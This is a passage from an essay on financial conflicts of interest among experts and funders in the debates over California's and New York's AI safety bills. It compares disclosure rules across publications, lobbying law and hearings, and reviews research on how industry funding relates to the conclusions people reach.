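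This is the closest parallel among the campaigns to the missing disclosure in Li's article. Followers of a lifestyle influencer expect a personal opinion, or at most an ad for a product. Lorenz had to trace the money to Build American AI. Build American AI has a public link to Leading the Future but does not disclose its donors, so a viewer who learned the sponsor's name still could not find out whose money paid for the video.

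### Public First and Anthropic

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. The group told Axios it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026 (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that. As a "social welfare" nonprofit, the group does not have to name its donors, so the public cannot see a full list of who gave the rest. It is less open about its donors than Leading the Future, whose main committee reports every large gift.

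Anthropic announced its own gifts of $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In July, Anthropic (2026) stated that both donations were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The February announcement did not mention this restriction, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the money backing candidates. Perhaps the restriction applied from the start and Anthropic saw no need to publicize it, or perhaps it clarified the terms later.

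The restriction is easy to keep and achieves little. By Koltai's figures, Public First Action had given its three super PACs about $24 million, well below what it had raised from donors other than Anthropic. But money that pays for public education frees other donations for elections, so Anthropic's gifts help the election campaign indirectly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Similarly, OpenAI's president paid for the other side's election spending while the company denied any part in it.

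In February Anthropic wrote that the policies it was funding were not for its own benefit, because they would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours". Some of these policies do go against its interests. Anthropic wants governments to test its models, fine it for unsafe practices and have the power to block a release, none of which a company would ordinarily pay to bring about. But it also wants tighter export controls on chips and action against rivals that train their models on the output of American models. Those measures would hold back its Chinese competitors, so not every policy on the list is a sacrifice.

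Public First has also spent heavily to support Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bills. In October 2026 it gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting his campaign for Congress, Hashim and Irwin reported. Wiener's SB 53 regulates Anthropic, which endorsed the bill after spending $200,000 on lobbying over its contents, according to the *San Francisco Public Press*.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists both Anthropic and OpenAI in a small group of companies, executives and investors that has given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits. That total may count Andreessen Horowitz's gifts twice. Campaign Legal Center objects to the scale of the spending whatever policy it supports, a more consistent position than that of activists who mention only the other side's donors.

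## Which disclosure rules applied to whom

Leading the Future reports its large donors because federal election law requires it. An expert who argues against a bill in a magazine or at a hearing may have no such duty, because the rules depend mostly on where the person speaks.

### Newspapers and magazines

Publications set their own rules for outside writers. *The New York Times*' guide for contributors, *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, requires guest writers to avoid "any conflict of interest or the appearance of such conflict." They must also tell the editors what professional or personal background connects them to the argument, and give a source for each factual claim so that the paper can check it.

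An editor following these rules might well have learned about World Labs before printing Li's article, and a fact-checker would have had to look into her claim about the kill switch. But the guide doesn't require the paper to tell readers what its editors learn. Read literally, it would also stop a founder from writing about a law that affects her company, even if she fully disclosed her interest.

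*Fortune* has published much less on the subject. Its guide to pitching stories (Fortune, 2021) mentioned a "vibrant commentary section" and asked freelancers to explain in under 500 words why their idea was original and why it mattered. The magazine does not appear to have made public any disclosure rule for commentary writers.

Some policy publications have explicit rules. Under Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Policy for Outside Contributors* (2016), outside authors should state their sources of financial support, but the guidelines apply only to pieces longer than 2,000 words. An article the length of a typical *New York Times* guest essay, 800 to 1,200 words, could appear on the Brookings website without a statement, although Brookings reviews every submission internally. Competition Policy International, which publishes articles on antitrust law, has a broader rule that requires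 authors to disclose any significant professional or financial interest in the subject of an article.

A disclosure rule helps readers only if editors apply it. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the *New York Times* columnist Nick Kristof had failed at least a dozen times to disclose that people in his columns had donated to his campaign for governor of Oregon. The paper had promised in 2022 that he would disclose such ties or not write about his donors. The *Times* reviewed his work in response to Semafor's questions. A writer in the Columbia Journalism Review described making *Wired*, Vox and the *British Medical Journal* add disclosures after publication.

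The Hastings Center's *Newspaper Op-Eds Should Disclose Authors’ Industry Ties* describes a case similar to Li's. *The Seattle Times* ran an opinion article by a doctor, Browd, without mentioning that he had cofounded a company that sold $950 football helmets. After readers complained, the paper added the company to his biography but left out his consulting for the National Football League. Some newspaper editors have told researchers they consider such disclosures unnecessary.

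### Journals and conferences

Scientific authors have much stricter disclosure duties. Many medical journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE (2023), a completed copy of the form, has separate lines for "stock or stock options" and for leadership or fiduciary roles, paid or unpaid. Authors must list all support for the paper itself, however old, and other relationships from the past 36 months.

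The instructions, as reprinted in ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, define a relevant interest broadly. Someone writing an article on how common high blood pressure is, for example, should declare ties to every maker of blood pressure drugs, even if the article does not mention the drugs. Under a similar rule for articles on AI regulation, Li would have had to declare World Labs whether or not SB 1047 covered it.

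Authors who are unsure whether to list something should list it. Like the Institute of Medicine's committee, the medical editors recognize conflicts that don't involve money, such as personal rivalries and intellectual beliefs. DergiPark's *Conflict of Interest Statement* quotes their passage on these conflicts.

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and NeurIPS is among the largest. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors to list funding for an accepted paper and any financial relationships from the previous 36 months that readers might think had influenced the work. The rule covers any organization "broadly relevant to the work", whatever the amount of money. Authors don't need to declare their main employer if the paper already names it. They add the statement to the final version, after reviewers have accepted the paper, so it plays no part in the decision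 to publish.

### Universities

Professors also report their outside interests to their employers. Stanford faculty report their activities every year and certify that they have complied with the university's policy, according to Stanford's *OPACS*. The policy covers both conflicts of interest and "conflicts of commitment", in which outside work takes too much of a professor's time. Stanford's *COI* normally limits outside professional work to thirteen days a quarter, or about one day a week. The University of California, where Jennifer Chayes was a dean when she co-led Newsom's working group, also expects its employees to disclose certain outside interests.

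Stanford's disclosure rules protect teaching and research. They let the university find out that a professor owns part of a company and decide whether she should supervise students who work there. A professor can meet all her obligations to Stanford and still appear in a magazine with no mention of the company, because the rules only require her to inform an administrator.

### Lobbying law

Lobbying laws are meant to show the public who is paying to influence legislation, so they apply mainly to people who receive or spend money for that purpose. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) sets out two ways an individual can qualify as a lobbyist in California. One is to earn $2,000 or more in a month for communicating directly with state officials on behalf of someone other than an employer. The other is to spend at least a third of one's paid working time in a month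 doing so for an employer. Testimony to the legislature counts as direct communication but an article does not, so Li's article did not make her a lobbyist.

Unpaid advocates don't have to register, and neither do employees with technical expertise who brief legislators alongside their employer's registered lobbyist. Yann LeCun, for example, could have explained open-weight models to senators this way while he worked for Meta, though Meta would still have had to report its spending on the lobbyist.

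Organizations without a lobbyist must report if they spend $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence legislation, including on campaigns that urge other people to contact officials. Ordinary membership dues to a trade association do not count toward this amount, so a company can help pay for the association's lobbying through its dues without filing its own report. Lobbying firms may also work for a client without charge and leave the client off their registration, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

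California audits a random 25 percent of its registered lobbying organizations each cycle, according to Alliance for Justice (2023), a group that advises nonprofits on advocacy. The audits do not cover people who never had to register.

New York's Lobbying Act defines lobbying more broadly, as any attempt to influence the passage or defeat of a bill or the governor's decision on it (New York State Senate, *Definitions*). People and organizations, including those lobbying on their own behalf, must report once their pay and expenses for lobbying exceed $5,000 in a year (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Reportable Lobbying Activity*).

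The exceptions cover most of what independent experts do. Talking to a journalist or editorial writer about the news is not lobbying, and neither is testifying at the legislature's request, unless the witness asked for the invitation (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Statutory Exceptions*). Organizations generally don't have to report the time of unpaid volunteers, except board members who lobby for a registered organization (Lawyers Alliance for New York, *Nonprofits and Lobbying FAQ*).

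### Witnesses before Congress

The US House of Representatives' Truth in Testimony rule requires every witness who does not represent a government to submit a CV and list any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing. Witnesses must also disclose whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organization with an interest in the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The committee must publish the disclosure statement no later than a day after the hearing, with redactions where needed to protect the witness's privacy or safety.

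If Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, who opposed SB 1047, had testified in the House about AI regulation, its disclosure rule would have required Ng to list his seat on Amazon's board and Li her position at World Labs. The rule does not require witnesses to disclose shares they own. It also does not cover research grants from companies, which are the most common tie between universities and the AI industry.

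Compliance used to be poor. In *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, POGO, a group that investigates the federal government, examined forms from three committees between 2016 and 2018. About 10 percent of the outside witnesses before the Foreign Affairs Committee filed no form. The Armed Services Committee had no publicly available form for 77 percent of its outside witnesses, although it told POGO that it had received some forms and not posted them.

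Some witnesses also read the rule narrowly. None of the Atlantic Council's experts reported foreign money related to their hearings, although the United Arab Emirates had given the think tank at least $1 million in 2017. House staff told POGO that experts invited as individuals did not have to disclose their employers' funding. Committees could still introduce these witnesses by their think tank titles.

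The version of the House rule that POGO quoted covered only government money, but the House has since extended it to fiduciary roles. Enforcement remains weak because a member can object on the House floor only after raising the problem in committee, and the only other penalty POGO found was the risk of public criticism. POGO noted that the Senate had no equivalent rule.

### State hearings and state advisers

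The AI safety bills were state bills, so the House rule did not apply to their hearings. In California and New York, a witness's legal duty to disclose came mainly from the lobbying laws. Neither state's lobbying laws require an unpaid expert who testifies to tell the committee what shares they own.

California requires its officials to declare their financial interests on a public form, the Statement of Economic Interests (Form 700). The requirement also covers outside consultants named in an agency's conflict-of-interest code. The published reports of Newsom's working group do not show whether anyone treated its members as such consultants, or whether the co-leads filed the form.

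People who lobby a group that advises the governor on AI may not have to register either. In 2026 the Fair Political Practices Commission advised that members of an expert panel set up by the State Water Board were not officials for this purpose, so contacting them directly did not make someone a lobbyist. That advice concerned one panel, but the same reasoning could apply to an AI advisory group.

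### The rules compared

| Where the argument appears | Who must disclose what | Who receives it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune commentary | No published rule | Nobody | Nothing |
| The New York Times guest essay | Writers explain their connection to the argument | The editors | Editors can reject the essay |
| Journal using the ICMJE form | Authors list shares, jobs, grants and board seats | The journal and its readers | Usually a late disclosure, if someone notices |
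| NeurIPS paper | Authors list funding and financial relationships | Readers of the paper | No published penalty |
| University, such as Stanford | Faculty report outside work and financial interests | The university | The university deals with it internally |
| California lobbying | Paid lobbyists and larger spenders report clients and payments | The state and the public | Random audits of registered organizations |
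| New York lobbying | Anyone with more than $5,000 a year in lobbying pay and expenses reports them | The state and the public | Enforcement by the state ethics commission |
| US House hearing | Outside witnesses list government money and fiduciary roles | The committee and the public | A procedural objection, or criticism |
| State legislative hearing | Only witnesses who must report as lobbyists | The state and the public | As for lobbying |
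| California officials and designated consultants | Financial interests, on Form 700 | The state and the public | Enforcement by the state ethics agency |
| Post on X | Nobody, unless it is part of paid lobbying | Nobody | Nothing |

### One professor, four audiences

Suppose a Stanford professor owns shares in an AI startup. She has no job or board seat there, and nobody pays her to discuss legislation. She thinks a state bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, and she makes that argument in four places.

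If she publishes in a journal that uses the medical editors' form, she lists the shares on the line for stock, and readers learn the company's name but not necessarily what the shares are worth. If she writes for a newspaper, her editor may ask about her interests, and readers learn what the editor prints, perhaps only that she teaches at Stanford. When she testifies at a hearing in Sacramento as a Stanford professor, she has no legal duty to disclose anything more. If she posts the argument on X, her followers see the description she wrote for her profile.

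The journal's readers are mostly other researchers, who could have checked much of her argument without knowing about the shares. The legislators have less expertise and will vote on the bill, but they learn less about her than the researchers do.

If she joined the startup's board, she would have to report that to a House committee but still not to a state one. If the startup paid her $2,000 in a month to talk to California legislators, she would have to register as a lobbyist, and the public could look up her client. The filings would show the payment, but they are not designed to show her shares, which might be worth far more.

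California law also bans lobbyists from accepting any payment that depends on whether a bill passes. The ban does not apply to the professor's shares, though their value may rise or fall with the bill. Unless someone pays a shareholder to speak, only custom governs the shareholder's interest, even though it is much larger than a lobbyist's fee.

### Closing the gap

The existing proposals mostly come from outside AI policy. POGO recommended that the Senate adopt the House rule and that witnesses disclose their employers' financial relationships even when they testify as individuals. The Hastings Center's article calls for newspapers to print the industry ties of opinion writers. At a New York City Council hearing in April 2024, witnesses focused on professional lobbyists and discussed better lobbying disclosure and limits on lobbying by former officials and political consultants, according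 to citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Governmental Operations, State & Federal Legislation* (2024).

None of these changes would fully cover a professor testifying about an AI bill in a state capitol. To do that, legislative committees would have to adopt a form like the House's and add a question about shares and corporate research funding. The question's wording would matter a great deal, because Li could have argued in good faith that SB 1047 did not affect World Labs, just as witnesses before the House decided that their foreign donors were irrelevant to the hearing. The medical editors' approach avoids this problem because authors declare ties to the whole industry and readers decide which ones matter.

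One objection to disclosing shareholdings is privacy, since they can reveal a good deal about a person's wealth and a public form stays public after the bill fails. But knowing that someone owns shares in a company is usually more useful to an audience than knowing exactly what the shares are worth. A form could ask only for the company's name and whether the holding is large by the standards of the person's profession, which would reveal much less than a full financial statement.

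Disclosure becomes a more serious burden if states extend existing lobbying law to unpaid experts. New York requires people who must report to keep a receipt or check for three years for every lobbying expense of $50 or more, and to itemize expenses above $75. Few graduate students would testify on those terms, while a company could assign the paperwork to its lawyers. A rule meant to expose corporate influence might then give companies an even larger share of the speaking time. A short witness form would take a few minutes, and most people would write "none".

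The free-speech objection is strongest against a law that covers newspaper articles and social media posts. Both states' lobbying laws already make exceptions for the press, and New York generally treats an appeal to the public as lobbying only if it takes a position on specific legislation and asks people to contact officials. The state's regulations also cover appeals that ask people to pass the message on. Lawyers Alliance for New York noted that no court had yet tested whether this extension is constitutional. A law requiring every professor who posts about a bill to list their investments would face much greater legal risk.

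Editors and legislative committees have more freedom. A magazine can make disclosure a condition of publication without involving the state. A committee can ask witnesses about their finances, but turning away a citizen who refused to answer would raise a free-speech problem. It might do better to let the person testify and record the refusal. Neither measure would apply to posts on X, where the professor would decide whether to name the company.

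## How much a financial tie says about an argument

A legislative committee that learned about a witness's shares would still have to decide how much to discount the testimony. That depends largely on whether the committee can check the witness's claims.

### Claims to check and claims to trust

Li's claim in *Fortune* that developers could lose AI models they had downloaded was wrong on the text of SB 1047, and it would have been just as wrong from someone with no investments. Andreessen Horowitz had a great deal of money at stake, but its complaint about the drafting of the shutdown clause had some merit. Dismissing that complaint because of the firm's investments would have been a circumstantial ad hominem, the mistake of rejecting an argument because of the speaker's circumstances instead of a flaw in the argument.

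A financial tie matters more for testimony, which people believe because of who gives it. Li also predicted that programmers would write less code and collaborate less if they feared losing the programs they built on. Legislators could not look that up, so believing it meant trusting both Li's knowledge of programmers and her impartiality. Her tie to World Labs was a reason to be less sure of her impartiality.

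Many disagreements about AI concern claims of this second kind. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into separate premises, and compared the optimists' premises with the pessimists'. On the risk of human extinction, forecasts and claims about cause and effect accounted for about two-thirds of the basic disagreements, and claims about present facts for only 19 percent. Legislators have to vote before events may show whether a forecast was right.

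Readers can check even a claim about a bill's text only if they have time to read the bill. An article can also mislead by omission, and a reader without the bill at hand would not have noticed that Li's article left out the exemptions for open-weight models. Knowing about a financial tie is a good reason to check an article's claims, but it is not a substitute for checking them.

### What company money does to medical research

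Medicine has the best evidence on how funding relates to conclusions, because researchers usually disclose who funded a trial and there are thousands of trials to compare. In 2017, Andreas Lundh led a review for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies that had compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favorable results for the product 27 percent more often than other studies did, and favorable conclusions 34 percent more often.

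The sponsored studies were no worse than the others on the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment (blinding). A reader who checked only the methods would often have found nothing wrong.

A sponsor can affect a trial in many ways that don't show up on such a checklist. It can compare its drug with a weak rival or fund only trials it expects to win. Sponsors also take part in the work itself. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* had published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one of them.

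More recent trials still mostly favor their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials that companies funded alone and 80 percent of those they funded with others.

An opinion article about a bill has no data for a sponsor to influence, so research on passive smoking is a closer comparison, because authors with and without ties were interpreting the same published evidence. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles published from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero found that an article's quality, topic, year and peer review status did not explain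 the difference.

The BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* described authors with industry ties as "88 times more likely" to reach the industry's conclusion, a figure that people still repeat. It is an odds ratio, adjusted for the articles' other features. The rates were 94 percent for authors with ties and 13 percent for those without, so authors with ties were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. That is still a very large gap. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

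The tobacco industry is an extreme case, however. Its lawyers sought out scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, and refused to pay for research that acknowledged the danger. Passive smoking is also harmful, so researchers can now count how many authors were wrong about it. Nobody can do the same for arguments about SB 1047, because the bill never took effect.

### What researchers have found about AI

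Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for money from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards from at least one of the companies. The share rose to 84 percent when they also counted past jobs and funding during graduate school.

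Those percentages leave out more than 100 professors whose websites gave too little information. If none of them had ties, the shares would be 29 and 47 percent. The four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field, and the data are now at least six years old. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that they could not prove any company intended to influence academics, because no lawsuit had forced technology companies to release internal documents, as lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to do. They did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, so the study shows how common the ties were but not whether they affected those conclusions.

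*The Grey Hoodie Project* also describes Google making this charge against Campaign for Accountability, a group that had criticized the company. Google dismissed its work on the grounds that the group received money from Oracle, a Google competitor.

The best recent study of this kind is about social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, had worked at those companies, or had collaborated with their employees. It counted ties only within the period each journal's disclosure rules covered. It found ties for 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent mentioned one anywhere. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties.

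Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that industry ties were unusually common in papers on why people share misinformation and scarce in papers on how the platforms themselves work. That pattern suits the companies because it directs attention to users. But it concerns the choice of subject, and the study did not examine whether researchers with ties reached conclusions friendlier to the companies on the same question.

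Studies of opinion about AI sort people by employer rather than by funding. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,013 American AI experts from August to October 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. Among experts at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. The two groups were about equally confident in the government's ability to regulate AI.

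Koçak and colleagues found a similar gap among podcast guests. Compared with academics, engineers and scientists from industry had a little over half the odds of reaching a pessimistic conclusion about AI rather than a neutral one. They made no claim about the reason for the gap.

The findings of *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* are harder to reconcile with the idea that companies play down danger. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Those at the leading labs were more likely than academics to expect AI to improve itself explosively. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, so at least six of the 11 current and former lab researchers did. Almost all participants favored transparency measures, which is as close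 as any of these studies comes to addressing the bills.

No published study appears to link researchers' funding to the positions they took on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Other work on money in AI research measures different things. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), for example, measures how often other papers cite company-funded ones. Anyone who claims that company money moved academic opinion on these bills is therefore extrapolating from research on medicine, tobacco and social media.

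In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined an article in which 17 researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had company roles that the article did not mention. They included Li and Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research. Percy Liang, who later advised California's working group, had cofounded the AI company Together.ai. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but the note did not name them.

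Casper and colleagues called the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests intent, but they gave no evidence of it. They also listed no such ties for the article's other 12 authors. Their better criticism is that the article's four proposed milestones were so vague that existing research might already have met some of them. Readers can check this by looking at the milestones.

### Influence or selection

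The differences between company and university experts may arise because money and colleagues change what people think, or because companies hire and fund people who already agree with them. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless is also less likely to apply to one, and Field and colleagues noted that "deep believers" in AI's potential tend to join the labs.

Tobacco companies deliberately sought scientists whose views already favored their position. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous industry links who might testify against limits on secondhand smoke. Such a scientist could truthfully say the money had not changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues said they could not tell whether companies had shifted researchers' priorities or had picked researchers whose priorities already suited them.

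The distinction matters to the accused because selection does not involve anyone changing their views for money. Selection was also unlikely in some of the cases over SB 1047. Investors presumably backed World Labs because of Li's record in computer vision, not her opinion of a state bill that was only a few months old.

One study of film reviews separated bias from shared taste. DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, tested whether newspapers and magazines gave better reviews to films made by their corporate owners. News Corp., for instance, owned both the *Wall Street Journal* and the film studio 20th Century Fox. A newspaper's critics might simply like the kind of film that Fox made, so DellaVigna and Hermle used a matching procedure based on the critics' reported preferences. They found no bias at News Corp.'s or Time Warner's outlets, and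 could rule out even small effects.

A researcher could do something similar for AI policy by collecting what computer scientists wrote about AI risk before 2023, then matching those who later took company money with those who held similar views but took none. If the first group was more likely to oppose SB 1047, that would be evidence of influence. Much of the information on positions already exists, because academics signed public statements for and against the bill. The study would also have to count those who stayed silent, since a grant might discourage a professor from criticizing a company without leading the professor to write in its favor.

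Grant competitions could provide even stronger evidence. Applicants who narrowly win a company's grant should resemble those who narrowly miss it, so a later difference in their opinions would probably be caused by the grant. But researchers would need the lists of unsuccessful applicants, which companies have little reason to release.

Both designs need accurate records of who received money and when. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public funding data, which included only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. A study that relied on such data would count many funded researchers as independent and so underestimate any effect of funding. Universities have better records in their conflict-of-interest files, but those are usually private.

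A single person's history is weaker evidence than either design. LeCun still opposed regulation after he left Meta, but by then he had his own company to protect.

### A worked example

A simple calculation can show how much a financial tie should change a reader's mind. Its rates are invented, since nobody has measured how often experts of any kind oppose good and bad bills.

Suppose a legislator considers a bill equally likely to be harmful or sound. Imagine 200 such bills, of which 100 are harmful. An independent expert opposes 70 of the harmful bills and mistakenly opposes 20 of the sound ones. Since 70 of the expert's 90 objections are correct, the expert's opposition to a bill raises the probability that it is harmful from 50 to 78 percent.

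Now suppose the expert owns shares that the bills might hurt. This expert opposes 95 of the harmful bills but also 70 of the sound ones. Of these 165 objections, 95 are correct, so the expert's opposition raises the probability of harm only to 58 percent. The legislator learns much more when the expert supports a bill. The expert supports only 35 of the 200 bills, and 30 of those are sound, so the probability that a supported bill is sound is 86 percent.

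| Speaker | Position | Share of harmful bills | Share of sound bills | What the legislator should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | Opposes | 70% | 20% | 78% likely to be harmful |
| Interested expert | Opposes | 95% | 70% | 58% likely to be harmful |
| Independent expert | Supports | 30% | 80% | 73% likely to be sound |
| Interested expert | Supports | 5% | 30% | 86% likely to be sound |

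The interested expert's opposition is still some evidence that a bill is harmful, because even this expert opposes harmful bills more often than sound ones. If the tie were weaker, and the expert opposed 75 of the harmful bills and 30 of the sound ones, the probability of harm would be 71 percent, close to the independent expert's figure. If the expert would oppose every bill, as Dan Hendrycks expected of venture capitalists, the opposition would leave the probability at 50 percent.

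In the same example, a legislator who mistakes the interested expert for an independent one because the tie wasn't disclosed will arrive at 78 percent instead of 58. Four interested opponents together provide almost as much evidence as one independent opponent, but only if each reached a conclusion separately, which signatories of a trade group's letter usually haven't done.

Choosing which experts to quote can mislead legislators as much as financial influence can, even when no expert has a tie. Suppose a politician who wants to defeat a bill can choose among ten independent experts. Each has a 20 percent chance of opposing a sound bill, so the chance that at least one of them does is 89 percent. For a harmful bill, it is almost 100 percent. If the bill was equally likely to be sound or harmful beforehand, learning that the politician found an opposing expert raises the probability of harm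 only to 53 percent, though the expert is sincere and may be independent. Pelosi quoted Li against SB 1047, and a supporter could have quoted Bengio or Hinton as easily. Legislators would learn more from a survey of experts who had not volunteered an opinion.

### Speaking against one's interest

The last row of the table describes a statement against interest. Courts rely on similar reasoning. The US Federal Rules of Evidence allow some secondhand statements that a reasonable person would have made only if they were true, because they could cost the speaker money or lead to a lawsuit.

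The September 2024 letter from more than 100 current and former AI company employees is the obvious example, since some signers worked for companies that opposed SB 1047. If we learned that a randomly chosen employee of such a company supported the bill, then under the invented rates the bill would be 86 percent likely to be sound.

But the people who signed were not randomly chosen. Suppose that 3,000 employees could have signed. At the rates in the table, 150 of them would support a harmful bill and 900 a sound one. If everyone who agreed with the letter had signed it, a total of just over 100 names would fit a harmful bill better. Many who agreed would not have risked signing, so the low total is weaker evidence against the bill than this suggests. Still, the public knows only who signed, not how many colleagues declined, so it cannot treat the letter as 100 separate statements against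 interest.

The signatories also differed in what they risked by signing. Anthropic had leaned toward the bill by then, so its employees were not contradicting their employer. Some former employees may have kept shares, but they no longer risked displeasing a manager. A current OpenAI employee took a larger risk, though mostly to their career, since one more signature was unlikely to change the bill's fate or the value of anyone's shares.

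Employees can also have non-financial interests in a bill. Someone who works on AI safety, for example, might gain influence inside a company if the law required safety testing. The letter is still better evidence than an equally long list of employees opposing the bill would have been, because opposing it was easier for them.

### How audiences react to disclosure

The calculation assumes that people who learn about a tie adjust their beliefs by the right amount. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues measured how much people adjust, using a randomized survey of economists and a representative sample of Americans. A conflict of interest reduced trust in an economics paper's findings by 28 percent on average. The conflicts included professional and ideological stakes as well as financial ones, and the effect varied a good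 deal by type. Using a model, they estimated that a paper with a conflict is worth 61 percent of one without. A reply in ProMarket accepted the logic of such a discount but questioned the assumption behind it about how common conflicted studies are.

The survey measured readers' beliefs about how biased a paper is, and those beliefs may be wrong. Readers may also react differently to advice from a person. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in a laboratory with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants, the estimators, guessed what each jar was worth and earned more for accurate guesses. Others, the advisers, could examine the jars more closely and sent the estimators a suggested value.

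Advisers who were paid for the estimators' accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimators guessed too high suggested about $20 if the estimators were not told this, and about $24 if they were. The estimators who were told discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their guesses averaged about $18, compared with $17 for those who were not told.

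Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the inflated advice. Advisers might feel morally free to exaggerate because the other person has been warned, or they might exaggerate strategically because they expect the other person to discount their advice. Their second paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), reported further experiments on both mechanisms. Later experiments with Sunita Sah found that people sometimes follow advice they distrust because rejecting it would look like an accusation. This pressure was weaker when they could decide in private.

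Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes and replies to three of these studies. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect and the people they advised learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same when people could punish bad advisers. Sah found the same in medical settings, where professionals are supposed to put patients first.

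Cain and Banker objected that these experiments made lying too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many advisers then gave a figure outside it, so anyone who saw the answer afterwards knew they had lied. Cain and Banker argued that most experts with a conflict face an uncertain question and sincerely settle on the answer that suits them, so nobody can catch them in a lie. Deck and Tracy gave advisers reputations to protect in a later coin-jar experiment. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, they warned that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

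Experts who write about AI bills have reputations to protect and rivals ready to correct them, but some of their claims can't be checked. Marcus disputed Li's account of the kill switch within days, much as feedback exposed the advisers in Koch and Schmidt's experiment. Her forecast about programmers was closer to the situation Cain and Banker had in mind, because the veto means it will never be tested. Disclosure is therefore most likely to restrain an author on points that readers could have checked anyway.

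The pressure to follow distrusted advice hardly applies to someone reading a magazine at home, though it might affect a legislator meeting a famous scientist. An admission can also win trust. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research in which investors found managers more credible, at least for a while, after the managers volunteered bad news about future earnings. When Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz said he clearly had a bias as a venture capitalist, some listeners may have believed the rest of what he said more readily.

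The advisers in the coin experiment knew before they gave their advice that the estimators would hear about their pay, so they could exaggerate in response. An author can't do this when a critic reveals a tie after the article appears. But a later disclosure can come too late to affect the decision on a bill. Lovely wrote about World Labs in *The Guardian* after Newsom had vetoed the bill.

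## The same test applied to supporters and opponents

In July 2024, three months before Lovely's article, a conflict-of-interest charge came out against Dan Hendrycks, one of SB 1047's main supporters, early enough for legislators to take it into account. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Brandon Gorrell reported in Pirate Wires, a publication on technology and politics, that Hendrycks had cofounded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing the safety of AI models. Gray Swan had been working in secret until it launched that week. SB 1047 required developers of covered models to hire outside auditors, so Gorrell asked whether Hendrycks would profit from a market he had helped to create. Hendrycks had testified for the bill on 2 July, before the launch.

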